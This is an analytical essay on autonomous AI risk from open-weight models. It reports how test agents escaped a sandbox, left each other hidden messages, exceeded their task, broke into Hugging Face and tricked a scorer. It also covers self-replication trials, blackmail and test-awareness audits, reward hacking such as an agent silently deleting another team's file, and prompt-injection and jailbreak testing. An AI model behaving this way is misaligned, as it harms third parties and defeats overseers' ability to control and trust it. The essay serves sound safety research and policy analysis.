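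The exact figures are uncertain, more so than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times are systematically wrong by as much as people differ from each other, horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

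Increasing an AI's time horizon by the same multiple can also take different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. The tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours.

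Real work is harder for AI models than METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections from METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's.

AI models also have weak judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests, said the poor results on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him, and called for much more work.

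The premise is therefore only half true. Agents can now do complex tasks when success is easy to check, but they remain unreliable at some open-ended ones. That unreliability is only partly reassuring, because the shop's runaway agent would need to copy files, rent a server and keep a program running, which are all software tasks with clear signs of success.

None of these results measures what a model is inclined to do. METR tests whether a model can complete a task it is given, so even a time horizon of a thousand hours wouldn't show that the model would do anything unasked.

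### How close open-weight models are

METR has measured few open-weight models. As of May 2026, the most recent in its public log was Kimi K2 Thinking, a November 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Other tests give a better idea of the gap.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It used short tasks that each need a specific skill, and longer exercises that require planning and carrying out an attack on a simulated network. Clark reports in *Import AI 465* that the models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap was wider on the long exercises than on the short tasks, which matters here because an agent acting alone has to link many steps together.

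*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, which may explain the difference. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* reported that an open-weight model had matched an American closed model within 93 days, though it still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on a separate index.

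A rough calculation converts these lags into time horizons. If the best closed models reach 27 hours and horizons double every 3.6 months, a model that is *L* months behind reaches 27 × 2^(−*L*/3.6) hours. That is about 12.5 hours for a lag of four months, 7 hours for seven months and 4 hours for ten. The lags come from different tests, so these estimates could be far off. But even the lowest is four times the horizon of the best model of any kind in March 2025.

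### Models that copy themselves

Researchers have also tested self-replication, the ability that worries people most. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) gave two open-weight models tools and told them to replicate themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1 produced a separate running copy of itself in half of the trials, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 did so in 90%. Both models were well behind the leading closed models at the time.

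The result shows that self-copying takes little skill under easy conditions. The models had access to their own weights, and nobody tried to stop them. They were also following an instruction, so the experiment did not test whether they would copy themselves on their own initiative.

AISI researchers made the problem more realistic in *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025). They divided replication in the wild into obtaining money and computing power, obtaining the weights, installing them on another machine, and staying there for a long time. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model tested, the closed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. It struggled with identity checks and with setting up a copy that would last. The researchers concluded that the models of early 2025 posed no credible threat of replicating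 out of control, but were improving fast.

Those tests are now old, and the weaknesses they showed were largely in persistence and planning, where agents have since improved a great deal.

RepliBench also suggests that open weights remove one obstacle for a model that tries to spread. A closed model would first have to get its weights past its developer's security, while an open model's weights are already public. The other obstacles remain, and the hardware requirement has grown. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so an agent would need a lot of expensive hardware to run a second copy. Smaller models are easier to run but less capable. It is therefore unclear how much removing the security obstacle adds to the risk, though researchers could study it.

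### Permissions

The NTIA's second premise was that loss of control would probably require more permissions and resources than people were giving AI systems in 2024. Companies now compete to make it easy to give agents both. Kimi's website, for example, advertises a product that will "Deploy 24/7 AI agents in one click". Moonshot AI also described a 48-hour run in which K3 designed and checked a computer chip by itself. The chip run was a developer's demonstration, and neither example shows how many businesses give agents their passwords. But companies no longer sell agents as tools that people keep tightly restricted.

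The premise also depended on agents having only the permissions people give them. In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI acquired many permissions that people had not given them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company didn't know whose system it was and reported the break-in to the police. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it wrote that the system might have run on either a closed model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions.

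The agents were OpenAI's, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had been testing how well its models could hack, and had deliberately reduced their tendency to refuse such work. The test environment was supposed to keep them off the open internet, but they got out, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them.

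According to OpenAI's longer account from August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release. Agents meant to work separately had found a way to leave each other messages, and they shared discoveries and divided up the work. Many were stuck, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier and riskier approaches.

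The damage was limited. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials but no tampering with the models its users download. According to Fortune (2026), the agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's later report said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and that it only simulated the effects of any destructive cloud commands it used.

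METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack. They most often joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They worked hard to make their cheating look legitimate to the scorer, but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

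#### What the incident says about autonomous AI

Bengio and colleagues think a real loss of control would require ability, tendency and opportunity, and the tests of time horizons and self-copying measure only ability. The incident also provides evidence about tendency, because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack inside a test, but nobody had asked them to attack another company. Some agents noted in their reasoning that they were probably exceeding their task but carried on. Others refused to take part because they thought it was unethical.

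The agents showed a tendency to cheat on a test, but the investigators did not find that they wanted freedom or power for its own sake. OpenAI's summary also mentions no attempt by the agents to copy their own weights elsewhere. People lost control of the agents for a time, but OpenAI was still able to shut them down. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". A sceptic can accept all of this and still regard human extinction as speculative in every sense of the word.

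The sceptic can't call lesser harms from autonomous AI speculative. Agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their work, and no person intended it. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An assessor using Kapoor and colleagues' framework would have to begin by naming a malicious actor, which this breach did not have.

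#### What it says about open weights

The models belonged to a closed developer, so the incident doesn't show that open release makes such events more likely. In some ways it weakens the case for relying on closed developers. An OpenAI team noticed related behaviour in late May, but the warning didn't reach the people who needed it. Hugging Face had found the intruder and announced the breach before OpenAI's alarm led to the discovery on 19 July. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack with GLM-5.2, a model whose weights it had downloaded.

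Other details support the opposite conclusion. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and locked it away. The developer of an open model with the same faults could not have done that to copies on other people's machines.

OpenAI also tested how much its usual protections would have helped. The instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring of models' reasoning, which it had not switched on for these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Anyone who ran a downloaded model without such protections would be running it unmonitored, much as OpenAI ran its model in July.

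OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. It sells closed models, so it has an interest in saying this, but the lags measured by AISI and others also suggest that open models will catch up within months. So the evidence came before comparable open models did, as the NTIA had hoped evidence from closed models would. But it came from an accident during a hacking test that OpenAI was running to find out what its models could do for an attacker.

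## What governments and developers test open-weight models for

Most of what government institutes have published on open-weight models is about hacking, as was the test that OpenAI's agents broke out of in July 2026. That month, CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, published an assessment of GLM-5.2 and then, jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), one of Kimi K3. Neither assessment covers misalignment or loss of control. Developers' tests have much the same emphasis, although Meta added loss of control to its safety policy in April 2026.

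### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the model's capabilities, security and safeguards, and compares it with leading American and Chinese models. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers, as any well-equipped user could. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

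| Test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
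| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The other three models in the table, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, are closed. CAISI tested them with their surrounding filters switched off, so customers would often get less help with hacking than these scores suggest. GLM-5.2 is far behind them on hacking and PortBench but close to level on science questions.

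To combine such scores, CAISI used item response theory, a method from exam marking. Each model has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*))

CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. On its chart scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead solves it about 91% of the time. CAISI uses the scale to find which older closed model GLM-5.2 matches. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, overall and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on hacking.

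The scale ranks models only by their success at the tasks people set them. An agent that solved every task but then ignored an order to stop could still rank highest.

### Hijacked agents and refused requests

The part of the assessment that sounds closest to autonomous AI risk, "agent security", is about hijacking. CAISI explains elsewhere that an attacker hijacks an agent by hiding malicious instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page.

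CAISI's test puts the model in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, plants instructions there, and checks whether the model carries them out. None of 31 publicly available attacks ever succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then had an automated system search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the American closed models.

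This test is useful to anyone who lets an agent read their mail, but it only covers cases where an outsider tries to take over the agent. The runaway agent in the shop example was following its owner's instruction to keep the shop running, and nobody had hijacked the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A model that resisted every hijacking attempt could still behave like either of them.

The safeguards tests measure how often a model refuses requests. CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safety training. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which ask for working attacks without mentioning any malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more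 often than the American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models.

CAISI tested the model only with its safety training intact, although it warns that people who run the weights themselves can get around the safeguards. It calls its safeguards results a lower bound because they show only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts.

### DeepSeek, Kimi and CAISI's mandate

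CAISI's earlier reports on open-weight models covered a similar range. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a summary from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reports that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow planted malicious instructions as agents running on leading American models. With a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also compared prices, counted downloads, and measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

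CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking, which it evaluated in November 2025, is shorter and covers capabilities, censorship and adoption. CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. The report has no results on hijacking, jailbreaks or misalignment.

CAISI's mandate explains much of this selection. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. NIST says it must also assess the capabilities of American and rival systems, the adoption of foreign ones, the state of international competition, and the security flaws and "malign foreign influence" that might come with using rivals' models. The mandate is based on the country a model comes from, not on whether its weights are public. One of the four American models in the DeepSeek comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was also open-weight.

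Models from any country might tend to ignore their operators, so an assessment framed as a contest between countries does not easily cover this risk. But CAISI's mandate could still cover some cases. If a foreign developer had secretly trained a model to sabotage certain users' work, those users would see it pursuing goals they had not given it, and CAISI could look for such behaviour as a security flaw.

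UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. Moonshot AI began offering K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The assessment came out on 23 July, so governments had some results before the weights were due. The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted.

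K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.2 scored 24%, slightly higher than its score in CAISI's earlier report. K3 did not achieve the most serious result, the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models achieved it in an average of 20 of them.

The institutes also tested K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself "when directed to do so and given initial network access". K3's safeguards did not prevent it from trying. Moonshot later published K3's weights, according to TechInformed.

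The network exercise is a demanding test of autonomy, in the sense of working for a long time without help, but it shows what K3 can do when instructed. Two days before the institutes published their results, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to. *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), a commentary from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, criticizes Washington and Beijing for spending that week arguing about whose models to use, when the most important news "was about what a model did".

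### How far open-weight models trail on hacking

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag is the time from a closed model's release to the release of an open-weight model that matches it. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require ten years' experience. It also tested the models on longer exercises, including one called The Last Ones.

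| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, network attack | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI, network attack | did worse than Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

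The last row falls outside AISI's headline range. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse in the network attack than a closed model released seven months earlier, which was not among the best models at hacking in its time. AISI treats the long exercises as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also thinks its results slightly underestimate what open-weight models can do, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

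When a model stalls partway through the network attack, UK AISI cannot tell from the progress charts whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not sustain a long plan. The difference may not matter to people defending a network, but it matters for autonomous AI risk. A model that loses track of long plans would also struggle to operate outside human control, whereas one that lacked only a single hacking technique might still run a rented server indefinitely.

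AISI warns against applying its results to abilities other than hacking, so the four to seven months are not an estimate of how long open-weight models will take to match closed ones at evading oversight. A government that wanted the NTIA's lead time for policymaking on that danger would have to measure that lag separately.

Open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at a network exercise cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices help hackers who want to run many attacks at once. They would also help an agent that used a stolen credit card to cover its own running costs.

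### How the institutes treat closed models

The institutes also focus on hacking when they test closed models. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* is about a closed model. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release on AISI's survey of two years of testing, lists cyber, chemistry and biology as examples of what AISI tests. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI runs the same capability tests on closed and open-weight models and reports nothing on misalignment for any of them.

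AISI has tested closed models for self-replication at least once, using RepliBench in 2025. Its 2026 results for the open-weight models GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 include no similar tests, although public weights remove one of the obstacles to self-replication.

AISI measures the gap in hacking ability because it gives defenders who have the best closed models time to prepare before attackers can get the same abilities without safeguards. AISI describes the danger from publishing highly capable models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Neither institute says in these assessments why it left out misalignment. For CAISI, the most likely reason is its mandate.

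The omission probably matters more for open-weight models, because their developers cannot correct every copy if government testers missed something.

AISI has since disclosed in an incident report that AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine hacking evaluation. As with OpenAI's agents, a test of hacking skill also produced evidence of what agents do outside their instructions. Records of other long hacking tests may contain similar evidence, but someone would have to look for it.

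### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, its researchers tested versions that they had deliberately made more dangerous, which CAISI did not do with GLM-5.2. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that developers usually report how often the released model refuses harmful requests, although a determined attacker will modify the model.

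They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch. They then played that attacker, rewarding the larger model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, and found that this could be done without damaging its other abilities. To make it better at biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data. For hacking, they had it practise on "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

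The biology version did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The hacking version came within three percentage points of o3 on professional-level puzzles, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). None of the models tested completed any of five simulated network attacks, even with hints.

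Wallace and colleagues also compared the modified gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and it scored the same or slightly higher on most biology tests. They had not fine-tuned the other models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what open-weight models could already do. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

#### Self-improvement and autonomy

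OpenAI's safety policy tracks three dangerous abilities: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement, which means doing the work of AI researchers. Wallace and colleagues made worst-case versions of the model for the first two but not for self-improvement, the closest of the three to autonomous AI risk. They say that the model was "not close to high capability" in self-improvement and that a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to raise such agentic abilities much.

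OpenAI tested the unmodified gpt-oss for self-improvement by having it fix faults in real software, reproduce code changes that OpenAI's own engineers had made, and replicate published AI research. The closed models o3 and o4-mini scored highest across these tests, though gpt-oss came within two points of o4-mini on the engineers' code changes. Given these scores, it was reasonable for OpenAI in August 2025 to focus its effort on biology and hacking.

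But a model does not have to be good at AI research to copy itself to a rented server or keep going after being told to stop. The model card has no section on either behaviour, or on scheming, in which a model hides what it is really trying to do. Its general safety tests cover forbidden content, jailbreaks, conflicting instructions, invented facts and bias. OpenAI brought in METR, which specialises in testing autonomy, as one of three outside reviewers, but their job was to check the malicious fine-tuning method. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations.

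The same method would work for some autonomous risks. Assessors usually have to find out whether a model tends to resist control, which is difficult. When the weights are published, however, somebody could train that tendency into the model on purpose, so a worst-case study can assume it. The assessor could fine-tune a copy to keep itself running and spread, put it in a sealed test network, and measure how far it got. The assessor would learn little about how often such behaviour arises by accident, but would learn how bad the consequences could be if it did.

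### Meta adds loss of control

Meta's first safety policy for advanced models, the *Frontier AI Framework*, covered only hacking and chemical and biological weapons. Meta (2025) said it wanted to focus on the most urgent catastrophes instead of "a wide range of theoretical risks" that its technology might never pose. It included a catastrophe only if it had an identifiable cause that testers could simulate, would do devastating harm, was impossible with existing tools, and would be either immediate or impossible to repair.

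Those criteria do not exclude loss of control. Other parts of the policy came closer to excluding it, because Meta defined a threat scenario as a way "different threat actors" might use a model to bring about a catastrophe. An assessor would have looked for a malicious person first, as with Kapoor and colleagues' framework.

The current version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026), adds loss of control as a third area of risk, under nearly the same criteria. It limits the term to cases where people have no feasible way to regain control of a system that could significantly affect the world. Meta thinks many of the eventual harms are impossible to foresee, so it tests for two failures that could lead to them: losing the ability to judge a model's safety before deployment, and losing the ability to monitor it in operation.

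Testing begins with fairly simple checks of whether the model can consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, change its behaviour during a safety test when asked to, or carry out a second task alongside its main one when their objectives compete. A model that passes any of these goes on to harder tests, such as evading a monitor. Meta also looks at what the model is inclined to do. Its examples of acceptable results are at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test called Agent Misalignment. Those limits look generous, but Meta expects to revise them as its methods mature.

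Meta once set aside "theoretical risks" but now has thresholds for loss of control. The revision that added them also relaxed what Meta must do after a dangerous result. The 2025 policy required Meta to stop developing a model at the highest level of risk and not to release one at the next level down. The new policy allows Meta to proceed in both cases if it can show that its safeguards reduce the risk enough.

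#### What the policy says about publishing weights

Meta writes that loss of control "may occur with similar probability with any type of deployment", including internal use, whereas hacking and weapons catastrophes are more likely to come from people misusing models available outside the company. If so, publishing the weights adds little or nothing to the risk of loss of control. Tse and colleagues assume something close to this.

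The claim is plausible for how often a model starts to misbehave. It is less plausible for what happens next, since Meta could shut down a model on its own servers but not one on somebody else's. The claim also fits poorly with Meta's own list of failures, which includes losing the ability to monitor a model in operation. A developer that publishes weights gives up most of that ability on release, though whoever runs the model can still monitor it.

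Meta has postponed testing for the scenarios in which open weights would probably make the most difference. It says people could lose the ability to contain AI if a model stole its own weights, acquired money or computing power, or replicated itself, but it considers the tests for these behaviors too immature to use yet.

The policy explicitly says that Meta will fine-tune a model to find the upper limit of its hacking abilities before publishing the weights. A general rule elsewhere calls for such training in any relevant area, which could include loss of control. The loss-of-control section does not say how the rule would apply, or set a stricter limit for open release.

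### Two weeks to prepare for GLM-5.3

Hacking was also the concern behind Z.ai's decision in August 2026 to delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. Axios reported that the company said its models had by then found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. The company said these included flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

GLM-5.3 is a fine-tuned version of GLM-5.2 with the same architecture. In Z.ai's own tests, the score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. CAISI had finished assessing GLM-5.2 five weeks before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. CAISI's scores fairly described the model people could download in June, but gave little indication of how much fine-tuning could improve it.

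The jump also weakens the assumption that fine-tuning does little to improve agentic abilities, which Wallace and colleagues made when they left out self-improvement. They made it about a different model and a limited attacker, and Z.ai has far more resources than most people who download weights. Still, an assessor in 2026 would need to test the assumption before relying on it.

Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws, and according to the same article it did not intend such a large improvement in exploiting them. The model learned to exploit flaws because that also earned rewards. Z.ai had been working to prevent reward hacking, in which a model collects its reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test. An assessor of autonomous risk would have wanted to know how often GLM-5.3 still reward-hacked,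 and whether it ever broke into systems without being asked to. Z.ai's public reasons for the delay were about what hackers might do with the model.

Anthropic's September report on GLM-5.3 also dealt only with misuse. Its findings about the model's hacking skill and weak safeguards both concern what the model would do for an attacker.

### Why misuse gets most of the tests

Testers have good practical reasons for this focus. People already use open models to attack others. Axios reports that researchers found open-source AI agents were used in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. Hacking tests also have clear results, since a model either finds the hidden text or doesn't, and ExploitBench divides an attack into 16 achievements that a computer can check. Testers can compare the result with the time an expert needs, or with last year's models, and tell defenders roughly how long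 they have.

Misalignment tests are much harder to interpret. A model may behave well only because it has recognised the test, and Meta lists this as a threat in its own right. The scenario may also be so contrived that bad behaviour in it means little outside the laboratory. There is no agreed pass mark. An institute that published a weak finding about a Chinese model's hidden intentions would also invite suspicion that it was making a political point.

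Once a model's weights are public, fine-tuning can make the results of both misalignment and refusal tests out of date. CAISI still tests refusals, reports the results and explains their limits. It could do the same with a test of whether an agent stops when told to.

The other difficulties justify giving misalignment results less weight than hacking scores, but they don't justify failing to say whether anyone has tested for misalignment. AISI states that its post on the capability gap covers only hacking. A business choosing a model to manage its servers could easily take good results in the "Agent Security" and "Safeguards" chapters of CAISI's GLM-5.2 report as a sign that the agent will stay within its instructions.

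## Assessments that include autonomous risk and what they recommend

A few testers outside government have looked for misalignment in open-weight models. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 only for hacking, but in August 2026 an independent auditor tested whether the model would blackmail people or lie to them. In December the security startup Gray Swan published figures on how often AI agents cheat. Both the auditor and Gray Swan found worrying behaviour that nobody had asked for, but neither measured how much publishing the weights adds to the danger. The main scientific reports discuss both open weights and loss of control, but mostly separately.

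### Blackmail and lying in Kimi K3

Earlier in 2026, Yong, Mahajan and colleagues evaluated an older Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, for misalignment as well as for weapons and hacking. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested K3 two weeks after Moonshot published its weights. Agarwal wanted to add an "intent-side audit" to the government assessment, which had covered what K3 could do.

The main test used three scenarios from a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues, designed to elicit blackmail, leaking secrets or murder. In the blackmail scenario, a model has found compromising information about the executive who is about to replace it. Agarwal ran each scenario 100 times, with a single prompt and no tools, so the model could only write what it would do.

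Agarwal tested K3 in two setups. In the first, K3 ran on Moonshot's own service, behind Moonshot's filter, and reasoned step by step before answering. In the second, another company hosted the published weights with no filter, and Agarwal switched the reasoning off. For comparison, Agarwal also tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro and two closed models.

| Model and setup | Blackmail (% of runs) | Honesty under pressure (MASK score, %) |
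|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, Moonshot's service | 4 | 94 |
| Kimi K3, published weights | 22 to 26 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 98 | 43 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 13 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (closed) | 0 | 85 |

K3's second blackmail figure is a range because Agarwal classified the answers in two ways. When run from its published weights, K3 never produced a leak or a murder, but in 95% of attempts it tried to persuade people on topics that undermine human control, compared with 7% on Moonshot's service.

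The gap between the two setups can't establish that open release makes a model more dangerous, because Agarwal changed two things at once. Removing the filter lets more bad answers reach the user, while switching off the reasoning may change the answers themselves. Someone who downloads K3 loses the filter but can keep the reasoning, and the audit has no results for that combination. An assessor deciding whether to publish the weights would need those results more than the results from either setup Agarwal tested.

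The filter had a large effect on another test. K3 appeared to refuse 70% of harmless requests on Moonshot's service, but it refused only 4% when the weights were run on their own. Agarwal traced the difference to the filter, which had returned empty answers. A filter that removes so many harmless answers probably hides some misaligned ones too, and people who run the weights themselves use the model without it.

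#### Models that recognise a test

Agarwal read 100 records of K3's reasoning and found that the model wrote in every one that it was being tested. In 42 it used the name of the test, "agentic misalignment", and in 53 it named Anthropic, whose researchers had devised the scenarios. One AI judge found such statements in 93 of the same records and another found them in 73, so automated counts of test awareness can be too low.

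K3 may therefore have behaved well on Moonshot's service because it recognised the scenario. But in the second setup, its awareness did not predict its behaviour. It stated that it was in a test in 98% of the murder runs and 91% of the blackmail runs, yet it never chose murder and often chose blackmail.

A model that recognises a scenario as fictional might also behave worse than it would in a real office, because it is playing a part. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to near the American level within months. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Agarwal counted this model as aware in only 1% of runs, but required an explicit statement that the model itself was being tested, so a remark that the scenario seemed fictional might not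 have qualified. The 98% blackmail rate is alarming, but role-playing could account for some of it.

#### What Agarwal concluded

Agarwal recommends that auditors publish a range of results and say whether each figure is likely to be too low or too high, because the results changed several-fold with the setup. Agarwal also thinks K3's remaining risk comes more from spreading dangerous knowledge and from later fine-tuning than from obvious misbehaviour in the model as shipped.

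The audit only partly supports that ranking. K3 answered 89% of questions about dangerous biology correctly, but Agarwal did not fine-tune it. K3 also had no tools in the tests, so they could not show whether it would copy its weights or ignore an order to stop. It did show obvious misbehaviour, writing a blackmail message in a quarter of runs.

### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists loss of control as one of four catastrophic risks, along with chemical weapons, biological weapons and harmful manipulation. The loss-of-control category includes a reward hacking test, which covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

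*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of whether AI agents cheat, with 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage space shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

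This is autonomous AI risk on a small scale. The user had a legitimate purpose and the agent caused the damage, so a test that looked for malicious requests would have found none. OpenAI's agents acted on a similar motive, on a larger scale, when they broke into Hugging Face to trick a test's scorer. Faisal also mentions August 2026 research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to show more serious misalignment.

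| Models | Weights | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | closed | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | closed | 4.1 each |
| Gemini 4 models | closed | 8.0 to 19.5 |
| Four open-weight models | open | 16.6 to 44.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | closed | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | closed | 62.8 |

The open-weight models came from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. They did much worse than the best closed models, but the two worst models were closed. The figures are imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

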